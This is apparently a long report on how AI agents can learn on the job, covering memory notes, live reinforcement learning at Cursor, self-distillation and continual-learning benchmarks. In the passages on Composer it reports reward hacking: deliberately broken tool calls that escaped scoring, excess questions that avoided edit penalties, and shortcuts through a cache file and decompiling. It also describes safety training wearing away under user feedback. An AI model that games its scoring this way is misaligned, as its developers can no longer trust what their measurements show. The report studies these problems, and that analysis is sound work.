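Workers can benefit from knowledge built into equipment and layout without learning it themselves. After the car plant changed its plastic, the parts fitted better for everybody, including workers who did not know why. But people may not notice that they depend on this knowledge, and it may be useless for the next product. The plant's new models started with high defect rates even though the workforce and most of the building were the same.

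The rest of an organisation's knowledge is in the relations between people, including knowing whom to ask, trusting the answer, and having someone with the authority to act on it. A list of faults on a whiteboard would have achieved little if managers hadn't dealt with them. A company can damage these relations without losing any employees. Lockheed's seniority rules could move people who had worked together into different jobs, and Wenger's trainees lost much of their help when they left the classroom.

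## Which human learning mechanisms AI systems can reproduce

An AI agent, like a factory, can store a lesson in several places, and the location affects how long the lesson lasts and who benefits from it.

### Where an agent can keep a lesson

Suppose an AI agent processes bills for a health insurer and pays a surgeon in full for two operations on the same day. A reviewer tells it that the patient's plan pays only half for the second operation.

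The correction first enters the agent's context window, so the agent can apply it from the next bill until the session ends. Context also takes up a lot of memory. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, gives figures for Llama 3 70B, an older model from Meta. The model needs 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token in its context, so a million tokens would fill 320 gigabytes, more than twice the size of the model. Its weights have room for only about 0.075 bits per token of training text. Newer designs store context more compactly.

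The agent could also write the rule in a note or in a skill file, which is a set of instructions that the software loads for a particular kind of task. People can read, correct and delete these files, but the files can go out of date, like any written procedure. OpenAI's *Dreaming* reports that ChatGPT's first memory feature, launched in April 2024, relied on strong cues, such as a user's request to remember something, and that its notes tended to go stale. The 2026 version revises its notes in the background, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip.

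The essay on Patel's site casts doubt on whether notes can build skill, with the example of saxophone students who each try the instrument once and then pass written advice to the next beginner. The objection is fair for a skill like spotting a suspicious bill, but much of claims processing consists of rules that can be written in a memo.

The insurer could instead change the software around the model. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the harness. It assembles the model's context, runs its tools, manages its memory and helps it recover from errors. A new check in the harness could block any full payment for a second operation under this plan. The check would work like the car plant's improved plastic, but it would catch only the mistake its author had in mind.

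Finally, a developer could train the lesson into the weights. The model could then apply it without looking it up, and may handle related cases better. But training usually takes many examples, and the lesson is hard to remove afterwards. If several insurers share the model, it might start halving payments under plans that pay in full.

### Verdicts from people at work

Developers have long trained models on verdicts before release. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in AI, also uses verdicts from its customers. Its Tab model suggests the next edit while a programmer types, and she presses the Tab key to accept. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the scoring with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the programmer will accept with probability p, the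 expected score for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best if it shows only suggestions with more than a 25 per cent chance of acceptance.

This kind of training needs fresh results from the version being trained, so Cursor released a new version and collected users' reactions every 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate, which implies that the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the improvement seems to have come from making no suggestion when the model had nothing useful to offer.

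Cursor later applied live training to Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours. Cursor records how users respond to the agent's work, turns billions of tokens of these interactions into scores, and uses the scores to adjust all the model's weights. It then runs the new version through automatic tests and releases it if they show no significant decline. Users' responses to that version supply the data for the next cycle.

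Cursor compared versions by giving them to different users. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the agent responded 10.3 per cent faster. The first two gains are small for so much data. Jackson and colleagues explain that the signal is noisy and that progress is visible only over large batches. The junior engineers at the online retailer, by contrast, had only a few comments on each code change to learn from.

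Composer also found ways to score well without doing better work. Cursor had been discarding examples with broken tool calls, so those examples couldn't lower the model's score. Composer learned to make broken calls when it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

In the other, subtler case, part of Composer's score came from its edits, so it could avoid a penalty by asking a question instead of making a risky change. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the scoring never made it better to stop asking and start editing. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less and changed the scoring before the trend went further.

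Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training, because users with real work to do will object. This protects only against faults users can see. A programmer will notice an agent that never edits anything, but code with a hidden security flaw may stay in place for months and count as a success.

Live training of this kind produces one model that all users share. According to the essay on Patel's site, Tab learns a single objective from more than 400 million requests a day, whereas one session contains too little data to train a model, though a person might learn plenty from it. So Cursor's method mainly improves the model's knowledge of the occupation and teaches it little about a particular employer, although Jackson and colleagues say Cursor is exploring versions tailored to individual organisations.

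### Corrections that users make anyway

A programmer who rejects a suggestion usually then writes the code she wanted. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses that code to correct a code-completion model at Tencent Cloud. The software records the text before and after the point where the model made its suggestion. When the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding text, the software treats whatever is now between them as the correct answer. Another language model trims this to the part she needed at the time, and training makes the original model more likely to produce it.

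The share of suggestions that users accepted rose from 25.7 to 35.7 per cent. The model also did better with programmers outside the company, so it had learned more than Tencent's habits. The method assumes that the code a programmer leaves in place is correct, but that code can contain bugs. It also doesn't give the model the reason for a change, although the model may infer one from many similar corrections.

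### Explanations and a model that teaches itself

A model can use an explanation as soon as it reads one. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a "grader" that checks an agent's work against a written standard. The grader works in its own context window, so the agent's reasoning doesn't influence it. If the work falls short, the grader points out what to change and the agent tries again, without any change to the weights.

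Cursor has found a way to train such advice into the weights. An agent working on a long task may make hundreds of tool calls, including one to a tool that doesn't exist. It gets an error message but may still finish the job, so the final score barely reflects the mistake. For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor added a hint at the point of the error, such as a reminder of the available tools. The hint made the model less likely to choose the wrong tool and more likely to choose a valid one. Cursor then trained the model, on that turn only, to move towards those probabilities without the hint. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the company used the same method to improve coding style and the way the model communicates.

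This is a form of on-policy self-distillation. Distillation trains a "student" model to match the probabilities of a "teacher" model. Here the same model is both student and teacher, but only the teacher sees the extra information. "On-policy" means that the teacher assesses the student's own attempts, which is more like a trainer watching a new claims processor handle a bill than handling one for her.

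*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the method works because a model can sometimes judge an answer better than it can produce one without help. The extra information might be a demonstration, a hint, or an error message received after the attempt. In the version for mathematics that *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes, it is the problem's correct answer.

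### The training objective

Let x be the task, c the extra context and y an answer that the student produces. The student, with weights θ, gives this answer the probability π_θ(y|x). The teacher gives it the probability π(y|x,c). Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, state the objective as making this quantity as small as possible:

L(θ) = D_KL(π_θ(·|x) ‖ π(·|x,c)) = E[log(π_θ(y|x) / π(y|x,c))]

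E is the average over the student's own answers. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. A model builds an answer one token at a time, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per token. The student therefore gets a separate signal for each token instead of one score for the whole answer.

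In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a user asks whether water is wet and requests a YES or NO answer. The model doesn't follow the instruction, and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." This complaint is c. The table shows invented probabilities for how the answer might begin.

| Start of the answer | Student | Teacher, with the complaint | log(teacher / student) |
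|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.2 | 0.6 | +1.1 |
| NO | 0.1 | 0.3 | +1.1 |
| A longer explanation | 0.7 | 0.1 | −1.9 |

Training makes YES and NO more likely and the explanation less likely, although nobody has scored any of the answers. YES remains twice as likely as NO, because the complaint contains no information about water.

The method needs no outcome score because the last column of the table does the same job. In ordinary reinforcement learning, developers have a reward r and look for a model that earns a lot of it without moving too far from the current model, π_k. The best such model is

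π*(y|x) ∝ π_k(y|x) · exp(r(y,x) / β)

where β sets how strongly the procedure resists change. Rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models:

r(y,x) = β[log π*(y|x) − log π_k(y|x)] + constant

Shenfeld and colleagues then assume that the current model, once it has seen a good demonstration, already behaves like π*. If so, β and the constant don't affect which answers are best, and the reward is simply

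r = log π(y|x,c) − log π_k(y|x)

The difference that the demonstration makes to the model's own behaviour has replaced the outcome score.

The results then depend on how good the teacher is. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on a task where a model has to choose the right software tool. The model succeeded 42 per cent of the time alone and 100 per cent of the time as the teacher, when it was given a demonstration. The demonstration was an expert answer to the same request, which makes the perfect score less impressive, but the researchers also read 50 of the teacher's reasoning traces and found them all valid. The teacher also stayed much closer to the original model than a model trained to copy the demonstrations did, and smaller changes tend to destroy fewer existing abilities. A model that learned three skills in turn from this kind of teacher kept the earlier ones, while ordinary training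 on demonstrations made it lose them.

Self-teaching works poorly when the model is too weak to be a good teacher. With about 3 billion weights, the self-taught model did worse than one trained to copy the demonstrations. It did 4 points better at 7 billion weights and 7 points better at 14 billion, so the method may suit today's much larger models well. Self-teaching also took about four times as long as ordinary training. The student sometimes copied the teacher's phrasing, beginning its answers with "Based on the text..." when it had no text.

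Doing without an outcome score is convenient, but if the teacher draws the wrong conclusion from its context, training will build that mistake into the weights, and there will be no result to check it against. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) points out that a bigger disagreement between teacher and student doesn't necessarily produce a more useful update. One way to ground the teacher's judgments is to show it what happened next. In *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (October 2026), the teacher reassesses each action after seeing its consequence, so the student can learn even from actions that failed.

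### Watching others

Models already learn from other people's work during pretraining, and developers also train them on recordings of skilled workers, as with the customer-support assistant. These recordings contain finished conversations or documents, so learning from them is different from sitting beside someone and seeing how she works.

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose something closer to an apprenticeship. Their agent first only observes a professional's conversations with other people. It then drafts work that she reviews in full. Next, she only has to approve its work before it takes effect, and eventually the agent acts alone while software monitors quality. The agent moves up a level only if it needs fewer corrections than before and few in total, and a person authorises the change. If quality drops, the system demotes the agent automatically.

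The arrangement resembles the way Alinsu raised its processors' payment limits. One weakness is that an agent may receive fewer corrections because its reviewer has stopped reading carefully. Weber and Taneja suggest planting occasional test cases to check for this.

Her corrections first go into a store of examples, which the software consults when a similar request comes in. This takes effect within hours and is easy to reverse. Once there are enough corrections, the developer can use them to change the weights, but Weber and Taneja don't say how many that takes.

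Weber and Taneja's pilot provides little evidence about learning by watching. It started from an existing collection of professional material, used 40 to 60 prompts per comparison, and had another language model score the answers. The average score rose from 0.72 to 0.96 after the material was turned into explicit descriptions of the professional's method and style. This supports writing good instructions, but it is harder to say whether an agent can work out such a method from observation, and they accept that many different methods could produce the same observed behaviour.

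### Practice on tasks the system makes for itself

AI developers already give models a kind of practice that would be too expensive for most employers to give workers. When Cursor's model Composer 2.5 began to solve most of its training problems, Cursor kept selecting and creating harder ones. In one type of exercise, an agent removes a feature from a working program and the model has to rebuild it. Tests from the original program show whether it has succeeded. Cursor used 25 times as many artificial tasks as it had for the previous version.

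This meets several of Ericsson's conditions for good practice, including suitable difficulty, quick feedback and plenty of repetition. But the model also found shortcuts. In one exercise, it used a leftover cache file to work out the definition of a function deleted for the exercise. In another, it decompiled a program to reconstruct the missing part.

Practice of this kind requires a task that can restart from the same point. Thousands of agents can each work on a copy of the same program, but they can't all place the same order on Amazon, so developers have to build imitation websites. Nobody can rerun a court case or an election. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* suggests that an agent might eventually build a simulation of a user's work and train in it between sessions, which the essay calls "dreaming".

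Its precedent is EfficientZero, a program that could probably beat a human novice at an unfamiliar Atari game after each had played for two hours. For every real step, the program played through dozens of simulated ones. But an Atari game is far simpler than an insurance office, and the essay calls the idea much more speculative than self-distillation. If the simulated office had the wrong payment rules, an agent that practised in it would learn to make incorrect payments.

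### Making lessons last

Anthropic and OpenAI also use the word "dreaming" for a process that changes an agent's notes but not its weights. Anthropic released its version to selected developers in May 2026 as a research preview. It runs on a schedule, reviewing past sessions for recurring mistakes and shared preferences, then rewriting the agents' notes. Developers can check the changes before they take effect, which seems worthwhile because earlier experiments showed that repeated rewriting can spoil good notes. Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, found that its agents' completion rate rose about sixfold in its tests, partly because they remembered how to get round problems with particular file types.

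Researchers have also tried to move recent experience into the weights. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) does this with a form of distillation in which the teacher may be the same model or a different one. In *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026), Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues at Google Research built a model in which some groups of weights change often and others rarely. During a "sleep" phase, the system activates unused weights in a slower group and trains them to hold what a faster group has learned, which adds new knowledge without overwriting the old. The model then generates practice material that emphasizes what it has just learned, and trains on it. Sleep improved the model's results on tests of new facts and of learning several tasks in a row, but this is still laboratory work.

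### Why developers usually keep the weights fixed

*Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) lists catastrophic forgetting among the fundamental challenges that remain despite the success of language models. Self-distillation reduces forgetting, but Shenfeld and colleagues say that models still lose some earlier abilities.

A model can also forget its safety training. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains that a model's training to refuse harmful requests is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned. It describes a hypothetical coding assistant that refuses to help with an attack on a computer system. Some users reply that they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. If the assistant learns from what satisfies users, it will gradually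 refuse less often, including when the user is lying.

Privacy is another reason. If a note contains a patient's diagnosis, the insurer can delete the note. Nobody has a reliable way to remove one fact from a model's weights, and a model shared by several companies might reveal the diagnosis to the wrong one. Weber and Taneja keep each organisation's corrections separate partly for this reason. They also point out that a company needs a lawful basis for recording a professional's conversations with clients before an agent observes any of them.

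Updating a model's weights as it learns also makes safety testing harder. Testers examine a particular set of weights, so their report describes the model people use only while those weights stay the same. Cursor's five-hour cycle leaves time for automatic tests, but not for experts to spend weeks checking whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Testing a model continually could also backfire if it learns from the tests. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a model may drift from the tested version before it must be retested.

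Fixing an agent's weights only partly solves this problem, because the agent may still behave differently from the version testers saw if its notes have changed. Notes are at least easy to inspect, and an organisation can restore an earlier version if a change causes trouble.

### Asking for help and noticing a weakness

People seek out some of their feedback and practice themselves. The retailer's engineers asked reviewers follow-up questions, and Beane's successful surgical residents looked for chances to practise. AI agents mostly receive whatever feedback their developers and users provide.

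Some recent systems can detect an agent's weaknesses. Anthropic's dreaming looks for mistakes that recur across sessions. Weber and Taneja's software scores an agent's work on six separate qualities, so it can detect when advice becomes less practical even if the style remains good. The usual response to a weakness is to change the agent's notes or procedure. A good trainer would also set extra practice on the weak point, but no product described here does this for a deployed agent.

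Agents ask questions, but usually to find out what the user wants now. A good junior employee also asks how she could have done better, even though the answer won't help with the job she just finished. Training an agent to do this would require a score that weighs the benefit to later work against the user's time. Such a score can easily go wrong, as Composer's excessive questions show.

Choosing whom to ask is harder still. Anthropic's lead agents can divide a job among specialist agents and check back with them, but completing the job this way doesn't teach the lead agent how to do it. The processors Wenger studied spent months finding out which colleagues gave reliable answers. An agent could in principle keep notes on which of the people and agents it works with are reliable, but it would also need permission to approach them and some way to tell good advice from bad.

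The table shows the situation in late 2026. "In use" means that a company has applied the method to a product, possibly before releasing it.

| Human mechanism | AI counterpart | Where the lesson is kept | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from a verdict | Reinforcement learning, including on live users' reactions | Weights | In use |
| Learning from a correction | Training on the user's final version | Weights | In use for code completion |
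| | Storing corrections for similar requests | Notes | Experimental in Weber and Taneja's system |
| Learning from an explanation | Instructions and graders' comments | Context window | In use |
| | Self-distillation from hints | Weights | In use before release |
| Watching others | Training on recorded work | Weights | In use |
| | Observing a professional at work | Notes, later weights | Experimental |
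| Self-set practice | Artificial tasks with automatic tests | Weights | In use before release |
| | Simulations of a particular user's work | Weights | Speculative |
| Lasting consolidation | Reviewing and rewriting notes in the background | Notes | In use; Anthropic's version is a preview |
| | Distilling a session's experience | Weights | Experimental |
| Noticing one's own weak point | Reviewing past sessions and monitoring quality | Notes and surrounding software | Early and partial |
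| Asking how to do better next time | Clarifying questions about the present task | Context window | No good counterpart |
| Seeking out the right teacher | Delegating to specialist agents | Context window | No good counterpart |

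## Whether AI systems improve with experience

Most AI agents do better when they keep their experience from earlier tasks, but the improvement varies greatly by task, and sometimes there is none. In late November 2026, the two best systems on the leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* had achieved about 24 per cent of the possible improvement. All twelve systems on the leaderboard use models from April 2026 or earlier, so the strongest current models might do better.

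Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested some newer models in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*. Experience helped the models find good solutions sooner but seldom improved the final result. The research group Epoch AI tests still newer models, including Claude Fable 5.1, on a board game, but it stopped publishing charts of how much they learn from repeated play in September 2026.

### Measuring gain

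Ordinary benchmarks start an agent fresh on each task, so nothing it learns in one task can help with the next. In a talk that AI Engineer (2026) wrote up, Berkeley doctoral student Parth Asawa compared this to restarting your life every time you do something.

A high score from an agent that keeps its notes doesn't show that it learned, because the score could come from ability it had all along. In *Continual Learning Exam*, agents kept their notes through 120 sequences of five professional assignments. The best system, Claude Opus 5 running in Anthropic's Claude Code, passed 47.7 per cent of the assignments with up to two attempts at each. It may have learned a lot along the way, or it may have been the most capable system from the start. To find out, the researchers would have to repeat the run with the agent's notes reset before each sequence.

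The pass rates within a sequence don't show whether AI systems improve with experience either, because an agent that fails one assignment never gets to the next. Opus 5 passed the first assignment in 86 per cent of the sequences and all five in 23 per cent. In the sequences where it passed the first four, it passed the fifth 70 per cent of the time. But those are the sequences that suited it best, so the 70 per cent figure has the same survivorship bias as a comparison of veterans with newcomers.

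The solution is to run the same system on the same tasks twice, once with its accumulated experience and once without:

gain = R_with − R_without

R_with is the system's average score when it keeps its experience, and R_without is its average score when it starts each task without that experience. A hard task lowers both scores, so comparing them largely removes the effect of differences in difficulty. Researchers can't make the same comparison with people because they can't reset a person's memory between tasks.

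A system that already scores 90 out of 100 has little room to improve, so researchers often divide the gain by the room available, as some studies of physics teaching do:

normalised gain = (R_with − R_without) / (R_max − R_without)

R_max is the highest possible score. Suppose agent A settles 60 of 100 insurance claims correctly without experience and 68 with it, while agent B settles 20 without experience and 44 with it. A is better at settling claims in both cases, but it gained only 8 of a possible 40 points, or 20 per cent. B gained 24 of a possible 80, or 30 per cent, so B has learned more.

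The normalised figure is unreliable near the top of the scale. If an agent goes from 95 to 96 by luck, its normalised gain is also 20 per cent.

### Finding the way around an unfamiliar database

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) applied this measure to six kinds of work. Agents fixed bugs in one body of code, tracked which radio channels were in use, estimated patients' survival from clinical studies, queried a database, played poker against an opponent with fixed weaknesses, and forecast furniture sales. The sequences contain 12 to 120 tasks each, for a total of 301 tasks. Each sequence has some hidden regularity that an agent can discover only by doing the work.

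The database contains Amazon product reviews, and the agent has to answer 40 questions about it. For each question, the agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries, and its score is the share of those 15 that it doesn't use.

Suppose an early question asks for the average price of electronics. The agent lists the tables and finds unhelpful names such as "g2_reviews". It looks at the columns and works out that "vrf" marks a verified purchase. It then discovers that electronics prices look far too high because they are in cents, while other products' prices are in dollars. If this takes 12 queries, the agent scores 0.2. If it remembers what it found, a later question about electronics might take three queries and score 0.8.

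Halfway through, the tables get new names and some columns change format. The agent has to notice that some of its knowledge is out of date and relearn that part without discarding the rest.

The table shows the normalised gains on Snorkel AI's leaderboard, averaged over the six kinds of work. "Plain context" means the model keeps the whole history in its context window. "Notepad" means the model writes and revises its own notes. Mem0 is a separate memory system that stores facts and retrieves the most relevant ones. ACE keeps a growing list of advice. The coding agents are Claude Code for Sonnet and OpenAI's Codex for GPT-5.4.

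| Model | Plain context | Notepad | Mem0 | ACE | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24% | 18% | | | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20% | | | | |
| GPT-5.4 | 19% | 16% | 22% | 8% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16% | | | | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 8% | | | |

The June paper gives slightly different figures. Its best result is 25.4 per cent, plus or minus 3.6 points, for Sonnet 4.6 with plain context. Asawa and colleagues concluded that plain context beats dedicated memory systems. The total scores support this, as do the results for ACE, which cost the most to run and achieved little. But GPT-5.4 gained at least as much with Mem0 as with plain context, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained more with a notepad. Short sequences may also favour plain context, because a system has less need to condense its history.

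The averages combine very different results across tasks. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 made 65 per cent of the possible improvement in sales forecasting and 44 per cent in the database task. With plain context, Sonnet's sales forecasts had improved by the third task and stayed better, but it learned almost nothing about the poker opponent, the body of code or the clinical studies. Experts who reviewed the clinical task thought an agent could learn it, yet no system did. The agents seem to have picked up on misleading correlations instead.

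Asawa and colleagues also describe a common failure in which an agent reaches a wrong conclusion early and sticks to it, even when feedback shows its answers are wrong. An agent that decides in its first few questions that every price is in dollars could go on overstating electronics prices a hundredfold. Jovanovic and Nyarko's ideal learner would recover from a bad start like this.

Some systems had trouble when conditions changed. GPT-5.4 with plain context did almost no better on the first task after a change than it would have with no experience. Most of its gain came after it had seen a few tasks of the new kind.

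### A faster start but a similar finish

Qin and colleagues gave five coding agents sequences of three to five related machine-learning problems, such as forecasting electricity use. Each agent had half an hour per problem and could try any number of solutions before submitting one. One copy of each agent kept its conversation and files from problem to problem, while another started afresh each time.

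The table shows the difference between the two copies in points out of 100. The middle column compares each copy's best score so far, averaged over the half-hour, so a copy does better if it finds good solutions early. The last column compares their final submissions.

| Model | Gain during the search | Gain in the final result |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 21.3 | 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.9 | 7.6 |
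| Claude Opus 5 | 7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.0 | 0.2 |

A quarter of the way through the half-hour, the experienced copies led by an average of 24 points, but by the deadline their lead had shrunk to 1.2. Most of the advantage came from reaching a first working solution sooner, by about nine minutes for Kimi K3 and Sonnet 4.6. Once Qin and colleagues controlled for the timing and quality of that first solution, no experienced agent searched better than its inexperienced copy.

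An experienced copy's advantage shrinks as the other copies catch up, just as the advantage of a new hire's earlier experience does, so its value depends on the deadline. If the work has to be done in ten minutes, the experienced copy is far more useful.

The negative results for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are too small to show that experience made the models worse. Qin and colleagues ran most comparisons only once, and when they repeated the GPT-5.6 Sol comparison, the final gains varied by up to 0.75 points. Both models also scored about 80 without experience, so they had less room to improve.

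In a further experiment, every agent started each problem from scratch but received written lessons, either from earlier problems in the same sequence or from an unrelated sequence. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both kinds of lesson improved the final result by similar amounts. The agents may have benefited more from general advice about how to work than from anything specific to electricity use.

### Four rounds at a simulated bank

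Tablan and colleagues tested whether the feedback that businesses already collect is enough for an agent to learn from. They used the simulated bank described earlier, with 97 customer-service tasks. The agent did every task once, then repeated the whole set three times. The agent without memory could also search the bank's policy documents, so any gain from memory came on top of ordinary document search.

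After each conversation, the agent with memory wrote down one rule in the form "when this happens, do that". In one version of the experiment, it received only a verdict of success or failure, so after a failure it could record what to avoid but not what to do instead. In the other version, it also received a correction after each failure.

Tablan and colleagues report that Mistral Large, an open-weight model, succeeded 1.6 times as often with verdicts as it did without memory, and 2.6 times as often with corrections. These improvements look less impressive as normalised gains, calculated here from the reported success rates.

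| Model and feedback | Success without memory | Success with memory | Ratio | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, verdicts | 6.4% | 10.3% | 1.6 | 4% |
| Mistral Large, corrections | 6.4% | 17.0% | 2.6 | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, corrections | 24.8% | 39.7% | 1.6 | 20% |

Sonnet 5 has the smaller ratio but achieved nearly twice as much of the possible improvement. These averages include the first round, when the agent had little or no relevant experience. By the fourth round, Mistral Large with corrections solved 23 of the 97 tasks and Sonnet 5 solved 48.

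Corrections helped most with tasks the agent couldn't do at all. Without memory, Mistral Large failed 84 of the tasks in all four rounds. It solved 22 of those at least once when it got corrections, compared with 5 when it got verdicts.

Mistral Large didn't retain corrections as well as Wenger's claims processors did. After succeeding at a task in the version with corrections, it succeeded again in the next round only 65 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for Sonnet 5. In the version with verdicts, Mistral Large repeated its successes 88 per cent of the time, probably because most of them were on tasks it could already do.

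The agent may only have been looking up the answer, since it received the solution to a task and then met the same task again. Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customer behaves differently each time and that the agent has to recognise which rule applies. They also had Mistral Large and Sonnet 5 use the rules each other had written. Mistral Large then succeeded 28.9 per cent of the time, and Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 24.8 to 31.4 per cent.

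The swap shows that one model can use another's notes, which would be valuable to a company that changes models every few months. It doesn't show that the notes help with new problems, because both models worked on the same 97 tasks. The first round is better evidence on that point, because by the later tasks the agent already had rules from dozens of earlier ones, yet it did about as well as the agent without memory. Tablan and colleagues think this is because each task depends on a different bank rule. If so, the experiment measures how well an agent handles recurring cases and gives little evidence of whether it gets better at bank work in general.

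The feedback was also always correct, whereas customers and reviewers are sometimes wrong. The memory system was the company's own product, so a replication by researchers with no financial stake in it would be useful.

### Which method suits which kind of change

All these agents had fixed weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared storing lessons in instructions, in weights and in compressed context. It tested eight methods on a small model, Qwen3-8B, and varied what changed between stages.

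In one test, the model learned three unrelated skills in turn: using software tools, answering questions about finance, and answering questions about biology. GEPA, a method that repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions, raised the finance score by almost 40 per cent, but nearly all of that improvement disappeared when the model moved on to biology. Self-distillation was the only method that left the model no worse than it started on any of the three skills.

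The second test used facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. A good learner would update those facts and leave the others alone. Self-distillation did badly, lowering the model's score on unchanged facts from about 0.30 to 0.15. GEPA learned the most new facts but also made the model less accurate on unchanged ones. Reinforcement learning best balanced learning new facts with retaining old ones.

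| Change between stages | More successful | Less successful |
|---|---|---|
| A new, unrelated skill | Self-distillation | Rewriting instructions |
| Some facts changed, others not | Reinforcement learning | Self-distillation |
| Weak, noisy patterns in share prices | Self-distillation | Reinforcement learning, rewriting instructions |

The results on share prices are somewhat suspect. The model read companies' annual reports and predicted whether their shares would rise over the next 30 days. With self-distillation, its accuracy on later years reached about 62 per cent. Kahneman and Klein would expect public information of this kind to have almost no predictive value, and in a rising market a model would also do well if it had just learned to answer "up" more often.

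Self-distillation may also be better at learning new facts than this comparison suggests. The teacher in the comparison was the model from the end of the previous stage, which pulls the student towards its old answers. Shenfeld and colleagues instead used the current model as the teacher and showed it a demonstration. Self-distillation also works better in larger models, so the ranking could change for the models companies use.

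In a fourth test, agents carried out chains of connected steps in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. Giving a larger Qwen model a growing list of advice raised its success rate on three-step chains from 32.4 to 46.5 per cent. Success on ten-step chains was close to zero, with or without learning.

*Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* looks more closely at what it means to have learned a fact. Its test, ImprintBench, uses news events, changes to programming tools and the changing preferences of individual users. It asks questions of six kinds, which are easiest to understand with an invented example. Suppose an insurer tells its agent that a plan now pays only half for a second operation on the same day. The agent should be able to:

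- state the new rule
- stop applying the old one
- understand what a colleague means by "last month's change"
- combine the rule with the patient's deductible to work out a payment
- apply the rule to a bill when nobody has mentioned it
- admit that it doesn't know whether other plans have changed too

ImprintBench revealed systematic failures both in systems that retrieve stored information and in systems that train it into the weights.

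### Whether there is anything to carry over

An agent can't gain from experience if its earlier tasks have nothing to do with its later ones. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) therefore designed task sequences so that part of an earlier solution would be useful later, and compared them with ordinary sequences that don't guarantee this. The difference between good and bad memory designs barely showed on the ordinary sequences and was clearer on the designed ones. So when an agent shows little gain, as on the first round at the bank, the choice of tasks may be the reason.

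Lessons can also carry over where they shouldn't. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026), an agent repaired several kinds of code over 12 rounds. With one memory shared across all kinds, it did slightly worse on average than an agent that never updated its memory. With a separate memory for each kind of task, it did about 6 percentage points better than both. Hu, Long and Wang (2026) describe a related problem, which is that old and new experiences compete for the limited space in an agent's context window.

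A longer test gives more encouraging results. *MetaClaw* (2026) simulates 30 working days with 10 to 15 tasks a day, under workplace rules that change in response to users' feedback. Before each task, the agent learns how its previous answer did. *SCLATE* (2026) ran ten models through all 346 tasks, and every model scored higher with each form of memory tested than with none. Adding a specialised memory system to an agent's built-in notes helped less reliably, lowering the score in 11 of 50 comparisons.

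### Comparing these results with people

None of these results comes with a human score on the same sequence of tasks. The experts who helped build Continual Learning Bench judged whether its tasks were realistic and possible to learn, but they didn't do the tasks themselves. Snorkel AI says it is working on a human baseline for some of the tasks.

A normalised gain of 24 per cent compares agents with a perfect score, so without a human baseline it doesn't show that they learn a quarter as well as people. A person might make 80 per cent of the possible improvement on the database and none on the clinical studies, where the patterns may be too well hidden for anyone to find in 20 tasks.

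Ratios are no better for this purpose. The insurance agents' 111-fold rise in sales and Mistral Large's 2.6-fold improvement both depend mainly on how low the learner started. Starting points would differ even on the same task. A language model can write a database query at once, whereas many office workers would first have to learn how, so they would show a large improvement that the model would not.

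Researchers could make a fair comparison without resetting anyone's memory by giving a group of data analysts the 40 database questions, with a different random order for each analyst. Some would get a given question first and others thirtieth, and the difference between their scores on it would estimate the human gain. Researchers would need to handle the change halfway through separately, but the method would work within each half.

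Even then, the comparison would cover only the first few days of a job. Continual Learning Bench's longest sequence has 120 tasks. An experienced processor at Alinsu, with a quota of over 60 claims a day, would finish MetaClaw's 346 tasks in less than six days. Qin and colleagues' sequences last two and a half hours at most, whereas people can keep improving at a job for months or years.

It is hard to say whether agents would do better or worse in longer tests. Learning a complex job can start slowly, so a short test could miss most of what an agent would eventually learn. On Qin and colleagues' artificial problems, four of the five agents gained more from experience on every later problem than on the first. But an agent with a longer history also has more outdated notes and early mistakes to hold on to. Asawa and colleagues kept their sequences short partly because longer ones would cost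 more and be harder to check.

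## Whether learning on the job is the missing piece that would make AI suddenly more valuable

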